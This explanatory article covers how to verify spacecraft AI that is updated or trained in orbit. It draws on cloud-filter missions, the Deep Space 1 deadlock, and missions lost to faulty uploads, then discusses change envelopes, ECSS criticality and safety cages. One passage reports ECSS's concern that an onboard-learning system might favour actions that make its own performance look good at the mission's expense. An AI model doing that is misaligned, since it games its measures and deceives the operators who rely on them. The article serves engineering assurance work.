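# Periodic self-checks for spacecraft AI that keeps learning and receives software updates in flight

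## How a spacecraft's AI changes after launch

Some spacecraft carry artificial intelligence (AI) software that sorts images, chooses targets or steers the vehicle without waiting for instructions from Earth. Engineers test this software before launch, but its behaviour can change afterwards. They may send up a new version, or the software may keep training in orbit. The camera's images may differ from those used in the tests, and radiation may cause errors in the computer. A periodic self-check is a set of tests that a deployed system runs, on a schedule or after a trigger, to check that it still works.

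### A filter that discards cloudy images

An Earth-observation satellite can take more pictures than its radio can transmit, and clouds spoil many of them. In 2020 the European Space Agency (ESA) flew a filter called CloudScout on a small satellite named Φ-Sat-1. CloudScout sorts the pictures in orbit so that the satellite transmits only those with less than 70% cloud cover.

CloudScout is a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine its output. Inference means running the model on a new picture to get an answer. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on correctly labeled pictures, measures the error, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small amount of new data.

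No pictures from the new camera existed before launch, so *CloudScout* (2020) took 21,546 images from Sentinel-2, an earlier European mission, converted them to resemble the new camera's output, and added random noise to half of the resulting set. On test pictures from this set, the model was right 92% of the time, with 1% false positives, meaning clear pictures that the satellite would have thrown away.

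The uplink carries radio transmissions from Earth to the spacecraft, and the downlink carries them from the spacecraft to Earth. Both work only during a contact window, when the satellite and a ground station can reach each other. ESA limited CloudScout to 5 megabytes so that engineers could replace it over the uplink during the mission. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 100 kilobytes a day of uplink and 1 megabyte a day of downlink, shared with other instruments. At those rates, a 5-megabyte model would take fifty days to send up and one full-resolution picture would take about a week to come down, so people on the ground cannot simply look through the pictures to see whether the filter still works.

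### Four sources of changed behaviour

The most deliberate change is retraining on Earth. Engineers download pictures from orbit, label them, train the model on them and send up the new weights. The CloudScout team planned to do this once real pictures arrived, and the WorldFloods payload has since demonstrated the full process, according to *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The model in service is the version whose outputs the spacecraft currently acts on, and a candidate is a new or retrained version awaiting permission to replace it. Retraining can alter every weight, so a candidate with a better average score may still fail on pictures that the model in service handled correctly. Engineers call each such failure a regression.

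A model file may behave differently in orbit than on the ground. Ground computers usually train models with 32-bit numbers, but CloudScout's flight chip accepts only 16-bit weights. *CloudScout* warns that the conversion can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. A command can also change the result without changing the weights. According to ESA's *AI for cloud detection*, the cloud application on Φsat-2, a later ESA satellite, has thresholds that operators can change on request.

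Training on board is the second source of change. OPS-SAT, SpIRIT and Edge Node Lite have all trained models in orbit, and *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the Edge Node Lite flight. The new weights are hard to test because they exist first on the spacecraft, so nobody on Earth has run them. With a link as low-bandwidth as SpIRIT's, engineers may not be able to download them in time to try.

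A model can also go wrong while its weights stay the same, because the data it receives in use may differ from its training data. This difference is called distribution shift. For a cloud filter, it might come from a new season, an ageing camera, or a region where ice or a salt lake looks much like cloud. Not every shift does harm, and Geng and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the mildest, only the incoming data have changed. In the second, the model's behaviour has also become inconsistent, which puts its reliability in question. In the third, degradation is confirmed because labels or other outside evidence show a loss in performance.

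That outside evidence may be hard to get, because a filter controls which pictures survive. If CloudScout begins to mistake snow for cloud, the satellite discards the clear pictures of snow that would have exposed the mistake and helped correct it. Geng and colleagues call this a self-blinding loop. The filter's accuracy, measured on the pictures that do arrive, may look excellent throughout.

The remaining source is corrupted hardware or memory. Wang (2026) explains in the survey *On-Orbit Space AI* that radiation can flip stored bits, crash a computer, or corrupt a result while everything appears to run normally. The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. For a weight of 0.5 in the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit gives about 0.5005, which will probably not change the result for any picture. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 32,768.

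These causes can look alike from the ground. If a filter rejects twice as many pictures this month as last, the reason might be a poor update, a damaged weight, an unfamiliar landscape or simply more cloud.

### What a pre-launch test result covers

CloudScout's 92% is a measurement of one set of weights on one collection of converted Sentinel-2 pictures. It does not directly measure how well a retrained version would perform, or how well the same weights would perform on kinds of pictures missing from the collection, and it applies only if the computer works.

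The gap can be wide even before anyone changes the model, as Φsat-2 shows. In *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026) built software to find unusual patches of sea, such as algal blooms and sediment plumes. The satellite had not yet flown, so they trained the software on images simulated from Sentinel-2 data. On those images, the stage that separates sea from everything else scored almost 94% on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and algae detection scored 72%.

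The team then ran the software on a real Φsat-2 picture in a ground replica of the satellite's systems and compared the results with those from ordinary servers. The anomaly scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.0006 on average. The software passed this test and later ran correctly in orbit, but on real pictures it marked large areas of normal sea as anomalous and labelled most of them as sediment.

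Szywala and colleagues suspect several causes. The simulated images contained reflectance values, but the real ones had not been converted to reflectance, and dividing their values to fit the expected range did not correct for this. The new camera also resolves details of 4.75 metres, compared with 10 to 60 metres for Sentinel-2. The team had inspected only two real images, by eye, so the trial gives no error rate, but it persuaded them to retrain on real data. They also distinguish two kinds of validation, and the difference matters for every later test. Functional validation establishes that the program computes what its designers intended, and scientific validation establishes that its answers about the sea are right.

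### What a periodic self-check is, and what it is not

A periodic self-check repeats part of the pre-launch testing in orbit, using the current model and the computer in its current condition. For the cloud filter, the check would rely mainly on two kinds of stored picture. A known-answer test is a stored input whose exact correct output engineers computed beforehand. If the filter once gave a picture a cloud probability of 0.8314 and now gives it 0.2, something is wrong in the computation, whether or not the picture is cloudy. A reference set is a collection of stored inputs with trusted labels, kept out of training and used to measure how well the model performs.

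Software updates affect these two tests differently. New weights change the model's outputs, so someone has to compute new known answers after every update. The labels in the reference set remain valid because they describe the pictures, such as whether one is cloudy. Neither test can detect distribution shift while its stored pictures stay the same. To detect it, the satellite needs recent pictures and a source of trusted labels for them.

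Spacecraft have long carried built-in tests that establish whether equipment works. *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators*, by Cora, Vacca and colleagues, describes a current example for AI hardware. (SEU stands for single-event upset, a disturbance from a single particle of radiation.) They added a self-test to a chip that speeds up neural networks, and it finds structural faults in the chip's array of calculating units during inference. Passing such a test means that the arithmetic is sound, but the chip could still run a badly retrained cloud filter that discards every clear picture of Greenland. A periodic self-check may include a built-in test, but it must also examine the AI's answers.

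Continuous monitoring also differs from a self-check because it looks for signs of trouble during the system's real work, when nobody knows the right answer yet. A self-check interrupts or accompanies that work with inputs whose right answers are already stored. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same division in ordinary software practice. Scenario-based testing feeds a program chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, while run-time monitoring examines a program as it executes. They note that monitoring uses few computing resources but observes only the executions that happen to occur. A self-check is limited instead to the cases somebody thought to store.

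### From frozen models to training in orbit

How much a self-check has to prove depends on how freely the model may change. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) expect practice to move through three or more phases.

In the near term, engineers train the model only on the ground, and the spacecraft runs it without further training. Because the model is frozen, there is ample time to test it before deployment. To test a neural network that directs where a small satellite points, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the flight processor connected to a simulator and eight more that added the attitude-control hardware. The ten processor tests exposed an error in how pointing commands were calculated.

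In an intermediate phase, engineers still train the AI on the ground, but they do so continuously with new data and send periodic updates to the spacecraft. Each update needs its own supporting evidence, and the time to gather it shrinks to the interval between updates.

Later, training may move on board. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this limits testing before new weights take effect, so they would rely heavily on watchdogs and guardrails, which monitor and restrain the model as it operates. Their framework describes a likely path for the first two phases. They consider verifying continuous learning in orbit "beyond the scope of this work" and say it will need supplementary techniques. They also concede that concrete verification steps are not yet established for any of the phases, which leaves designers of self-checks for a model that learns in flight without a settled procedure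 to follow.

Demonstrations have gone well beyond the routine practice that the phases describe. Hobbs and colleagues write that onboard training may become possible, but three of them also worked on Edge Node Lite, which trained a model in orbit in August 2025.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

Even a long test campaign on the ground does not guarantee that a frozen model is safe. The best-documented evidence comes from Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in October 1998. Its Remote Agent software received goals from Earth, planned how to meet them, carried out the plan and diagnosed faults. It used explicit rules and models of the spacecraft, with no trained neural network.

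NASA tested the Remote Agent extensively, but two accounts of how many bugs were found are hard to reconcile. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, count more than 800 bugs found and resolved in six months on their simpler test computers. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, put the figure at 100 to 200 over eighteen months. The most realistic test equipment was scarce, and on one such testbed the team could complete only ten tests in four weeks.

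Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. By about 7 a.m. California time the next day, the team saw that the software had failed to order the ion engine to stop thrusting. The probe was healthy, but the part of the software that executes plans had frozen. Engineers gathered what information they could, then halted the experiment with roughly 70% of its objectives complete.

They found the cause that afternoon. The program ran as several threads, separate sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor, and one stretch of code lacked protection against interruption at the wrong moment. If two threads reached it in an unlucky order, they would deadlock, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. Nayak and colleagues report that this had never happened in thousands of runs through the same code on the ground, and Havelund and colleagues report that more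 than 300 hours of system-level testing had missed it.

In 1997, Havelund's group had already found a fault with the same structure as the one in flight, in another part of the software. They used a different method, model checking, in which a tool works through every possible ordering of events in a simplified copy of a program. The fault was in a background task that checked for new events and went to sleep if it found none. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the task would not notice it.

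The team wrote a patch within a day, but the Deep Space 1 project refused to uplink it because it had undergone too little testing and the fault seemed very unlikely to recur. On 21 May the unpatched software ran a new six-hour scenario and met the remaining objectives. The project had followed the same policy before the flight, when a review board turned down 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. Every repair altered a system that had already gone through several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat those tests.

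Remote Agent was an experiment, so NASA did not hold it to its testing standards for flight software. The fault, a deadlock, was there from the start and was not caused by drift. The episode shows that software can pass a long run of tests and still contain a serious fault that depends on rare timing. A self-check that replayed the same scenarios in orbit would very probably have missed the deadlock too. The team discovered it because an expected command never came, and detecting a missing command is a task for monitoring.

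### Flights from 1998 to 2026

The launch dates below come from Lupu and colleagues' list of missions, except for the exact day of the Φ-Sat-1 launch, which comes from *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026).

- October 1998: Deep Space 1 launches; Remote Agent controls it the following May.
- November 2000: NASA's Earth Observing-1 launches and becomes the first spacecraft to use machine learning.
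- June 2004: the French satellite DEMETER launches with a neural network for analysing wave measurements.
- December 2013: IPEX launches with an image classifier whose training used four hand-labelled pictures.
- December 2019: OPS-SAT launches and later hosts the first retraining of an onboard model on live flight data.
- 3 September 2020: Φ-Sat-1 launches with CloudScout.
- January 2022: D-Orbit's ION SCV004 launches; researchers later train a cloud detector on board.
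- August 2024: Φsat-2 launches with several AI applications.
- August 2025: Edge Node Lite trains an image model on a graphics processor in orbit.
- Later in 2025: the company Starcloud trains a small language model in orbit.
- 2026: Joukhadar and colleagues report that SpIRIT fine-tuned its cloud detector in orbit with labels from Earth.

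## Missions damaged or lost after faulty in-flight changes

Deep Space 1's managers refused an untested patch, and the losses of earlier and later missions show why such caution is common. Viking Lander 1 (1982), Phobos 1 (1988), Mars Global Surveyor (2006) and Hitomi (2016) all stopped working after operators on Earth sent them a small, faulty change. None of the four accidents involved machine learning. The responsible space agencies published their own accounts of all but Phobos 1, for which the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from histories and the press.

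These four failures were picked from decades of in-flight changes, so they cannot show how often an update goes wrong. Changes have also rescued missions. *Beyond Earth* (2018), NASA's chronicle of deep-space flights, describes how Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, the instrument that uses the stars to work out which way a spacecraft is pointing, in November 1999. The team spent months building a new attitude-control system that could work without it. A ban on in-flight changes would have ended the mission two years early, before the probe flew past Comet Borrelly in 2001.

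### Viking Lander 1, 1982

By January 1982, after more than five years on Mars, three of the Viking lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, describes the remedy, a new routine that would discharge the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. A ground station sent it on 19 November 1982. The lander should have transmitted during the same contact, but no signal came.

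Engineers first suspected that a low-voltage switch had tripped. Within about a week they realised that the new battery data had overwritten the pointing parameters for the main antenna. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna. With the antenna turned away from Earth, the lander could not transmit home, and a correction could reach it only weakly, if at all.

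The team used an old simulation of the lander to find out where the antenna would point if the computer read battery numbers as directions. In that case, the antenna would point at Earth only by chance, on particular days. The team kept sending commands, at up to 80 kilowatts, until February 1983, and the project ended that March. The lander never replied, so nobody could confirm its final state. Mudgway records other suspicions, including that the computer had switched off.

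Ten months earlier, in case the lander's remaining receiver failed, the team had loaded a backup program that would start transmitting automatically after about two months without contact. But the program relied on the same antenna and pointing parameters, and no automatic transmission arrived.

Station staff loaded commands by hand, and a separate team routinely read them back and validated the bit patterns. This check confirms that the station will send the intended bits, but it cannot detect that they are addressed to the wrong part of memory. Comparing each destination address with a map of the memory in use would have caught the error. Running the new load through the lander simulation before sending it would very probably have caught it too.

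### Phobos 1, 1988

On 29 August 1988, controllers meant to switch on a gamma-ray instrument aboard the Soviet probe Phobos 1, which was on its way to Mars. According to NASA, a programming error produced a command that turned off the orientation and stabilisation system instead. The solar panels swung away from the Sun and the probe lost power. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Roald Sagdeev, who headed the institute responsible, blamed the accidental omission of one character.

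This error took effect at once, and controllers discovered the loss when the probe stayed silent at the next scheduled session, on 2 September. *Brief history of the Phobos mission* (Sagdeev and Zakharov, 1989) dates the loss of contact a day earlier. A short contact soon after the upload to check whether attitude control was still on would probably have exposed the mistake while the batteries held some charge.

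A mistyped command could still trigger, in flight, a function meant for ground testing. One version of the story says that a whole ground-test routine had been left in the probe's memory, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The Space Review says operators would switch off attitude control only in ground testing, and also blames a lack of safeguards in the flight operating system. NASA's chronicle mentions no test routine.

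This should concern anyone designing a periodic self-check, which deliberately puts test code on board. If a routine tests a cloud filter on stored pictures, its results must not reach the program that deletes pictures. A routine that corrupts weights to test an error detector should be unable to change the model in service. A single mistyped command should not be able to start either routine.

### Mars Global Surveyor, 2006

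The loss of Mars Global Surveyor began with a memory check that correctly found a mismatch. The orbiter had two redundant control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings, including the angle of the main antenna in contingency mode, an emergency state that the spacecraft enters after a fault. In September 2005, operators updated this angle on the two systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but when a later readout of the full memory revealed it, the team set out to make the copies match.

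In June 2006, operators of Mars Global Surveyor sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses on the spacecraft. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, finds that the mistake corrupted two independent parameters. One error disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn, and the other changed where the antenna would point in contingency mode.

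Nothing visible happened for five months. Then, on 2 November, a command to turn the panels for temperature control drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software registered a jammed drive and put the orbiter into contingency mode, with one battery facing the Sun. The battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and ended charging early on every orbit. The second battery could not carry the full load, and both were probably flat within 12 hours. Controllers could not see any of this because the antenna now pointed away from Earth.

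Comparing a second full memory readout in June with a copy of the memory's intended contents would have revealed two settings that had been changed unintentionally. The board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. It also concluded that periodic reviews should have confirmed that the control parameters still suited the spacecraft's state, which is close to recommending a periodic self-check for conventional software.

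In this case, an exact comparison of two copies in the first readout flagged a harmless difference, and the repair that followed destroyed the mission. Whoever sets the pass mark for a self-check should decide beforehand which discrepancies are worth repairing and treat each repair as another change that needs checking.

### Hitomi, 2016

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched the Hitomi X-ray observatory on 17 February 2016. In orbit, Hitomi extended a long boom carrying instruments, which shifted its mass, so operators had to update the values used to control its thrusters. They sent the wrong values, and JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

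On 25 February JAXA and its support contractor decided to recalculate the thruster table from the thrusters' actual performance, a task missing from the written operations plan. One software tool produced 24 numbers, including six negative ones that had to be entered in the next tool as positive numbers. The operator, who was doing the job for the first time and without a manual, entered them with their minus signs. A contractor's employee asked a colleague aloud to run the simulator but did not make clear that the new table needed verifying, and nobody verified it. JAXA did not confirm the preparation either, and operators sent the table on 28 February.

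The table converts a requested turning force into a firing time for each of four thrusters. JAXA illustrates the fault with simplified numbers. In its example, the software requests 100 units of turning force in the negative direction about one axis, and thrusters 2 and 4 should supply that force. As a last step, to save fuel, the software subtracts the lowest of the four firing times from all of them.

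| Thruster | Correct firing time | Time computed with the minus signs | Time after subtracting the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

Thrusters 1 and 3 fire and push the satellite in the opposite direction to the one intended. A command meant to stop a positive spin speeds it up instead, and the software then commands more thrust.

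For 27 days this did no harm, because Hitomi normally turned by changing the speed of motor-driven reaction wheels. A separate fault then brought the table into use. On 26 March, after a planned turn, the star tracker dropped out at a moment that left the software with a false estimate that the satellite was rotating at about 22 degrees an hour. The software used the wheels to counteract this nonexistent rotation, which set the satellite rotating. When the star tracker recovered, the software rejected its readings because they differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree. A sun sensor could have shown which was right, but the designers had left it out of the decision to enter safe mode, partly to avoid interrupting observations unnecessarily.

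After about six hours the wheels reached their limit and the software switched to a safe mode that used the thrusters, which spun the satellite until its solar panels and boom broke off. By JAXA's analysis, those parts fail at 90 to 150 degrees a second, depending on the part and the axis. The original error was far smaller, at 22 degrees an hour, and a working safe mode should have handled it.

One simulator run would have shown the satellite speeding up. Even a rule rejecting any table with a negative number would have caught the error. JAXA later told its projects to use parameters verified before launch where possible, and to send others only after testing them on a simulator or something comparable. Any procedure for admitting updates could adopt the same rule.

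### Patterns across the accidents

The changes to Viking, Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi corrupted stored data, and the agencies' accounts describe no damage to the program code. A checksum, a short number computed from a file to reveal alterations, would therefore have found nothing wrong with the code on any of the three. It would also have found nothing wrong with Hitomi's faulty table, because the satellite stored exactly what operators had sent. Checking for damage in transmission is worthwhile, but it does not test whether operators sent the right data or sent it to the right place.

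Some errors showed quickly, Viking's within one contact and Phobos 1's within days. On Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi, though, the bad values were in settings not used in everyday operation, so weeks or months of trouble-free flight were no evidence that those settings were sound. A self-check of only the everyday functions would have passed every time. Practising emergency modes in orbit can be dangerous, however, because on Hitomi a long enough rehearsal could have started the fatal spin. Reading the stored values back and running the emergency mode with them in a ground simulator would have carried no such risk.

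In the same three accidents, the fallback depended on the altered values. Viking's automatic transmission used antenna angles that had been overwritten, Mars Global Surveyor's contingency mode used a corrupted angle, and Hitomi's safe mode used the faulty thruster table. Engineers had planned for a dead receiver, a jammed panel and overloaded wheels, but each fallback relied on the stored settings being right. A golden image (a protected, read-only copy of the basic flight software) has the same weakness if it reads its settings from memory that updates can change.

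### How far the comparison with learned models goes

A model's weights are also data, so an operator can replace all of them without changing the program, or send them to the wrong address by mistake. The model depends on ordinary settings too, such as the thresholds that Φsat-2's operators can change and the factors that scale a camera's raw values before the model receives them. A wrong scale factor resembles Hitomi's minus signs, because two pieces of software interpret the same number differently. A known-answer test that starts from the raw picture would expose the error. The fallback problem also applies to models. If a spacecraft returns to its old cloud filter but keeps the threshold chosen for the new one, the old filter may not behave as it did before.

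Hitomi's rejection of its star tracker resembles the cloud filter's self-blinding loop, because in both cases a system that may be faulty controls the evidence that could reveal the fault. JAXA's remedy was to use independent measurements, such as sun sensor output or solar panel power. The equivalent for a learned model is trusted labels from another source.

The comparison fails when engineers need to locate the fault. Investigators could identify six minus signs on Hitomi and two corrupted settings on Mars Global Surveyor because the correct values were known. No document gives the correct value of any single weight in a retrained model. Negative weights are normal, so checking signs would not help, and a memory readout that matches the uploaded file bit for bit proves only that the file arrived intact. If the retrained filter mistakes snow for cloud, the cause is usually spread over many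 weights that each look normal, so engineers cannot fix it by correcting one entry.

Testing the model's behaviour is therefore the main option, and it is harder than it would have been for Hitomi. The faulty thruster table gave a wrong result whenever the software requested a negative turn, so one simulated recovery would probably have exposed the error, and the correct result could be calculated from the laws of motion. A retrained filter may be right on thousands of pictures but wrong on clear snow under a low Sun, and the reference set has to include such pictures to catch the error.

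## Setting the limits of change before launch

The mission team needs a pass mark to test a retrained cloud filter, and should preferably set it before launch. If the team first discusses the pass mark when a candidate has performed poorly and the contact window is closing, it will be tempted to lower the mark.

Before launch, the team needs a document that defines an envelope of permitted change. It specifies which functions and weights may change, how much authority the model has over the spacecraft, the minimum performance it must meet, and who approves changes. These decisions depend on one another. If a model's mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the team can let it change often on modest evidence.

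### A cloud filter

For a filter like CloudScout, the way it sorts pictures may change, but the programs that delete and transmit them stay as they are. The envelope also has to cover the decision threshold and the factors that scale the camera's raw values.

The team might allow full replacement of the weights from Earth but let the satellite retrain only the last layer, as SpIRIT did. However, limiting how many weights change does not limit how much the behaviour changes. In a typical classifier, the last layer receives a list of numbers that earlier layers computed from the picture. It multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score *s*, which it converts to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of −2.2 means a 10% probability of cloud. Adding 5 to the constant raises that to 94%, so changing one number can make the filter reject nearly every clear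 picture.

Limiting the size of the change works better. If the earlier layers and the constant stay fixed, the score can move by no more than the length of the change in the weights (treated as a vector) times the length of the list of numbers. If the software caps the length of the list at 10 and the team allows a change of length 0.05, no picture's score can move by more than 0.5. A picture rated 10% cloudy can then rise only to about 15%, and with a threshold of 50%, only pictures previously rated between 38% and 62% can cross the threshold. The team has to measure the change from the launch version rather than from the previous update, because ten updates of that length could together move a score by 5.

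Limiting the filter's authority to delete pictures matters most, because deletion makes its mistakes permanent. The team could let the filter mark pictures for deletion while a separate program keeps a random 1% of the rejected ones and transmits reduced copies. That small sample would prevent the filter from erasing all the evidence of its own mistakes.

The team needs a minimum score for each important kind of scene and a separate limit on clear pictures thrown away, because an average score can stay high when the filter fails on a rare kind of scene. If clear snow makes up 2% of the pictures, a filter that gets every one of them wrong loses at most two percentage points of overall accuracy. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), written by engineers from European space agencies and industry, advises testing such groups separately.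 As a rule of thumb, it regards an F1 score above 0.9 as very good and advises discarding models below 0.8, but it stresses that the acceptable level depends on the application. Φsat-2's algae detection, at 72%, would have fallen below 0.8 even on simulated images.

### An attitude controller

An attitude controller keeps the spacecraft pointing the right way. It reads sensors such as the star tracker and commands reaction wheels or thrusters, so each command changes what the sensors measure next. After a bad turn, the spacecraft starts its next turn from the wrong orientation, whereas misjudging one picture doesn't affect the next.

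A simplified controller shows how abruptly retraining can cause a loss of control. Suppose the controller measures the pointing error once a second and commands a turn equal to *g* times that error. The remaining error is then (1 − *g*) times the old one. At *g* = 0.5, the error halves every second. At *g* = 1.5, the spacecraft overshoots, but the error still halves in size. At *g* = 2.2, each overshoot is 20% larger than the last, and an error of one degree grows to 38 degrees after 20 seconds. Retraining that raised *g* from 1.5 to 2.2, an increase of less than 50%, would therefore turn a working controller into one that loses control of the spacecraft. A negative *g*, the fault on Hitomi, also makes the error grow.

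Everything else on board also depends on pointing, including the solar panels and the radio link engineers would need for a repair. Phobos 1 went silent before its ground controllers knew anything was wrong. The team therefore has to judge a pointing controller by its worst run, although it can average a filter's performance over thousands of pictures.

The table compares envelopes for the two systems on an imaginary mission. The figures are illustrative.

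| Decision | Cloud filter | Attitude controller |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that may change | Sorting of pictures | Choice of turns during planned observations |
| Functions that stay fixed | Deletion and transmission | Safe mode, sensor selection, thruster table |
| Weights that may change | All, from Earth; the last layer on board, within a size limit | None on board; replacement from Earth only |
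| Authority | Marks pictures; a separate program deletes all but a random 1% | Requests turns of up to 0.5 degrees a second; conventional software refuses faster ones |
| Minimum performance | 90% correct in every kind of scene; at most 1% of clear pictures rejected | Reaches the target in every simulated run, including runs with a failed wheel or star tracker |
| Who approves a change | Payload team leader; on-board updates follow rules agreed in advance | Mission change board, after simulator runs |

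In both columns any operator should be able to order a rollback without a meeting, provided the old version returns with its own settings.

### How criticality determines the evidence needed

Under ECSS, each piece of software already gets a criticality category from A to D, which determines how strictly a project must treat it. The category depends on the worst consequence of a failure and whether a backup (hardware, other software or an operating procedure) could prevent that consequence. Software is in category A if its failure would be catastrophic, for example by killing someone, and it has no backup. It is in B if its failure would be catastrophic but it has a backup, or if its failure could end the mission and it has no backup. Category C covers possible loss of the mission with a backup, or major degradation of the mission without one. Everything less serious is in D.

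An attitude controller with no backup is in category B, because losing control can end the mission. Adding an independent safe mode moves the controller to C, but if the safe mode is software, that software is in B. The backup therefore shifts the strict requirements from a neural network to a simpler program that engineers know how to verify. A cloud filter that could ruin months of observations is in C, or in D if operators can reliably switch it off in time.

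The handbook covers only categories B, C and D. The boundary with category A is open to interpretation, because ECSS's safety table lists "loss of system" among catastrophic consequences. A project that takes this to include the loss of its own satellite would put a controller without a backup in category A, which the handbook doesn't cover.

For the categories it covers, ECSS describes tests in which engineers try inputs unlike the training data, add noise, craft inputs meant to fool the model, and flip bits in the weights to imitate radiation. They should repeat the evaluation after converting the model for the flight chip, and again on the chip itself. ECSS also discusses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that every input in a given range produces an output in a safe range. It warns that such proofs are difficult for all but very simple networks.

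PASSIONS Consortium's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software* (2023), a study for ESA, proposes making formal verification mandatory for highly critical systems, alongside testing. The researchers tried the available verification tools and found that each worked only for particular kinds of network and that none was mature enough for industrial use. They would therefore also require a separate mechanism to contain the model's errors. For less critical systems, they consider simulation and testing sufficient. They had not yet applied their method to a real project.

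NASA is more restrictive about where projects may use AI. *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in its software handbook, recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical functions unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case, a documented argument covering the hazards, the measures against them and the remaining risk. NASA also states that nobody can yet provably certify machine learning for safety-critical roles. The topic is guidance, but AI software must meet the agency's general software requirements, currently NPR 7150.2D, which took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027.

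### The safety cage

Because nobody can prove much about a large network, ECSS relies heavily on a "safety cage", a form of runtime assurance in which conventional software or hardware monitors the model and intervenes before its output can cause serious harm. It may block the output or force the spacecraft to take a different action.

In one of ECSS's examples, a spacecraft approaches another in orbit, and a neural network estimates the distance between them from camera images. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predicted motion with noisy measurements, separately calculates the limits within which that distance should lie. If the estimate falls outside those limits, the cage raises an alarm, and the spacecraft can ignore the network or move away.

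ECSS advises against using one learned model to guard another: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." In category B, it suggests keeping the cage's hardware, including power and memory, as separate as possible from the model's. The cage's rules need careful tuning to block dangerous outputs without wasting the model's abilities. An update can upset that balance, so ECSS tells designers to consider in advance how a new model will affect the cage.

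Automatic limits suit an attitude controller well because sensors and the laws of motion provide an independent check. The cloud filter has no comparable check. Software could suspend deletion whenever the filter rejects more than 95% of a day's pictures, but a cloudy week would trigger that rule, and the rule would miss a filter whose only error was discarding cloud-free pictures of snow. The controller needs tighter limits, but they are easier to enforce automatically. The filter's team has to rely more on labelled pictures and on keeping mistakes reversible.

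### What the guidance leaves open after launch

ECSS gives two reasons why a tested model may get worse in service. Its inputs may come to differ from its training data (distribution shift), or the right response may change. For example, after an engine fails, a controller designed for a full set of engines will steer badly. ECSS therefore advises teams to log the model's inputs and outputs, keep the original model and stable later versions, and build in a secure way to upload new weights. It also advises against replacing the old model all at once, and suggests first running the candidate in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs but the spacecraft ignores its outputs.

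ECSS recommends sending data to Earth, reduced in size if necessary, and retraining the model there. It considers training during operation unsuitable for space systems in general, "except for rather simple models", and gives three reasons. Training needs a special computing environment. Running or assessing regression tests requires sending large amounts of data to the developers. The system may also fall into a loop in which it favours actions that produce data that make its performance look good, to the detriment of the mission.

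The ECSS handbook's largest omission is on-board training, which it leaves out of scope as unlikely in the near future. But OPS-SAT had already retrained a model in orbit before the handbook appeared in November 2024. The handbook only briefly suggests checking the health of the data on board or sending samples of the training data to Earth for review. It is also slightly inconsistent, because its chapter on safety cages does mention applications that retrain continuously. The chapter tells designers to consider what kind of cage would keep such an application safe, but doesn't describe one. The failure analysis assumes that training raises no safety issues. That is reasonable for training on Earth, but on a satellite the training program may compete with flight software for power, memory and processor time.

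Even for models trained on the ground, designers of self-checks will find no set interval for repeating the tests, no numerical limit on drift and no named person who approves updates. NASA asks each project to document drift thresholds, the conditions that trigger retraining, and rollback procedures, but does not supply values for them, so the project has to choose and defend its own. A universal drift limit would probably be useless, because a 2% loss of accuracy matters little in a cloud filter whose deletions can be reversed but could be fatal in a docking sensor.

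A later project may fill some of the gaps. ESA is funding KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space to work with its technology centre, ESTEC, on a plan and software for verifying machine learning in space. They will test both on detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth, and they hope the work will help extend the ECSS handbook. The project's stated aims do not mention onboard training.

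### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation regulators are also concentrating their first certification efforts on frozen models, which stop learning before they enter service, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). According to a summary on the blog 120magl, they exclude systems that learn during operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. These exclusions closely match the gaps in the ECSS handbook.

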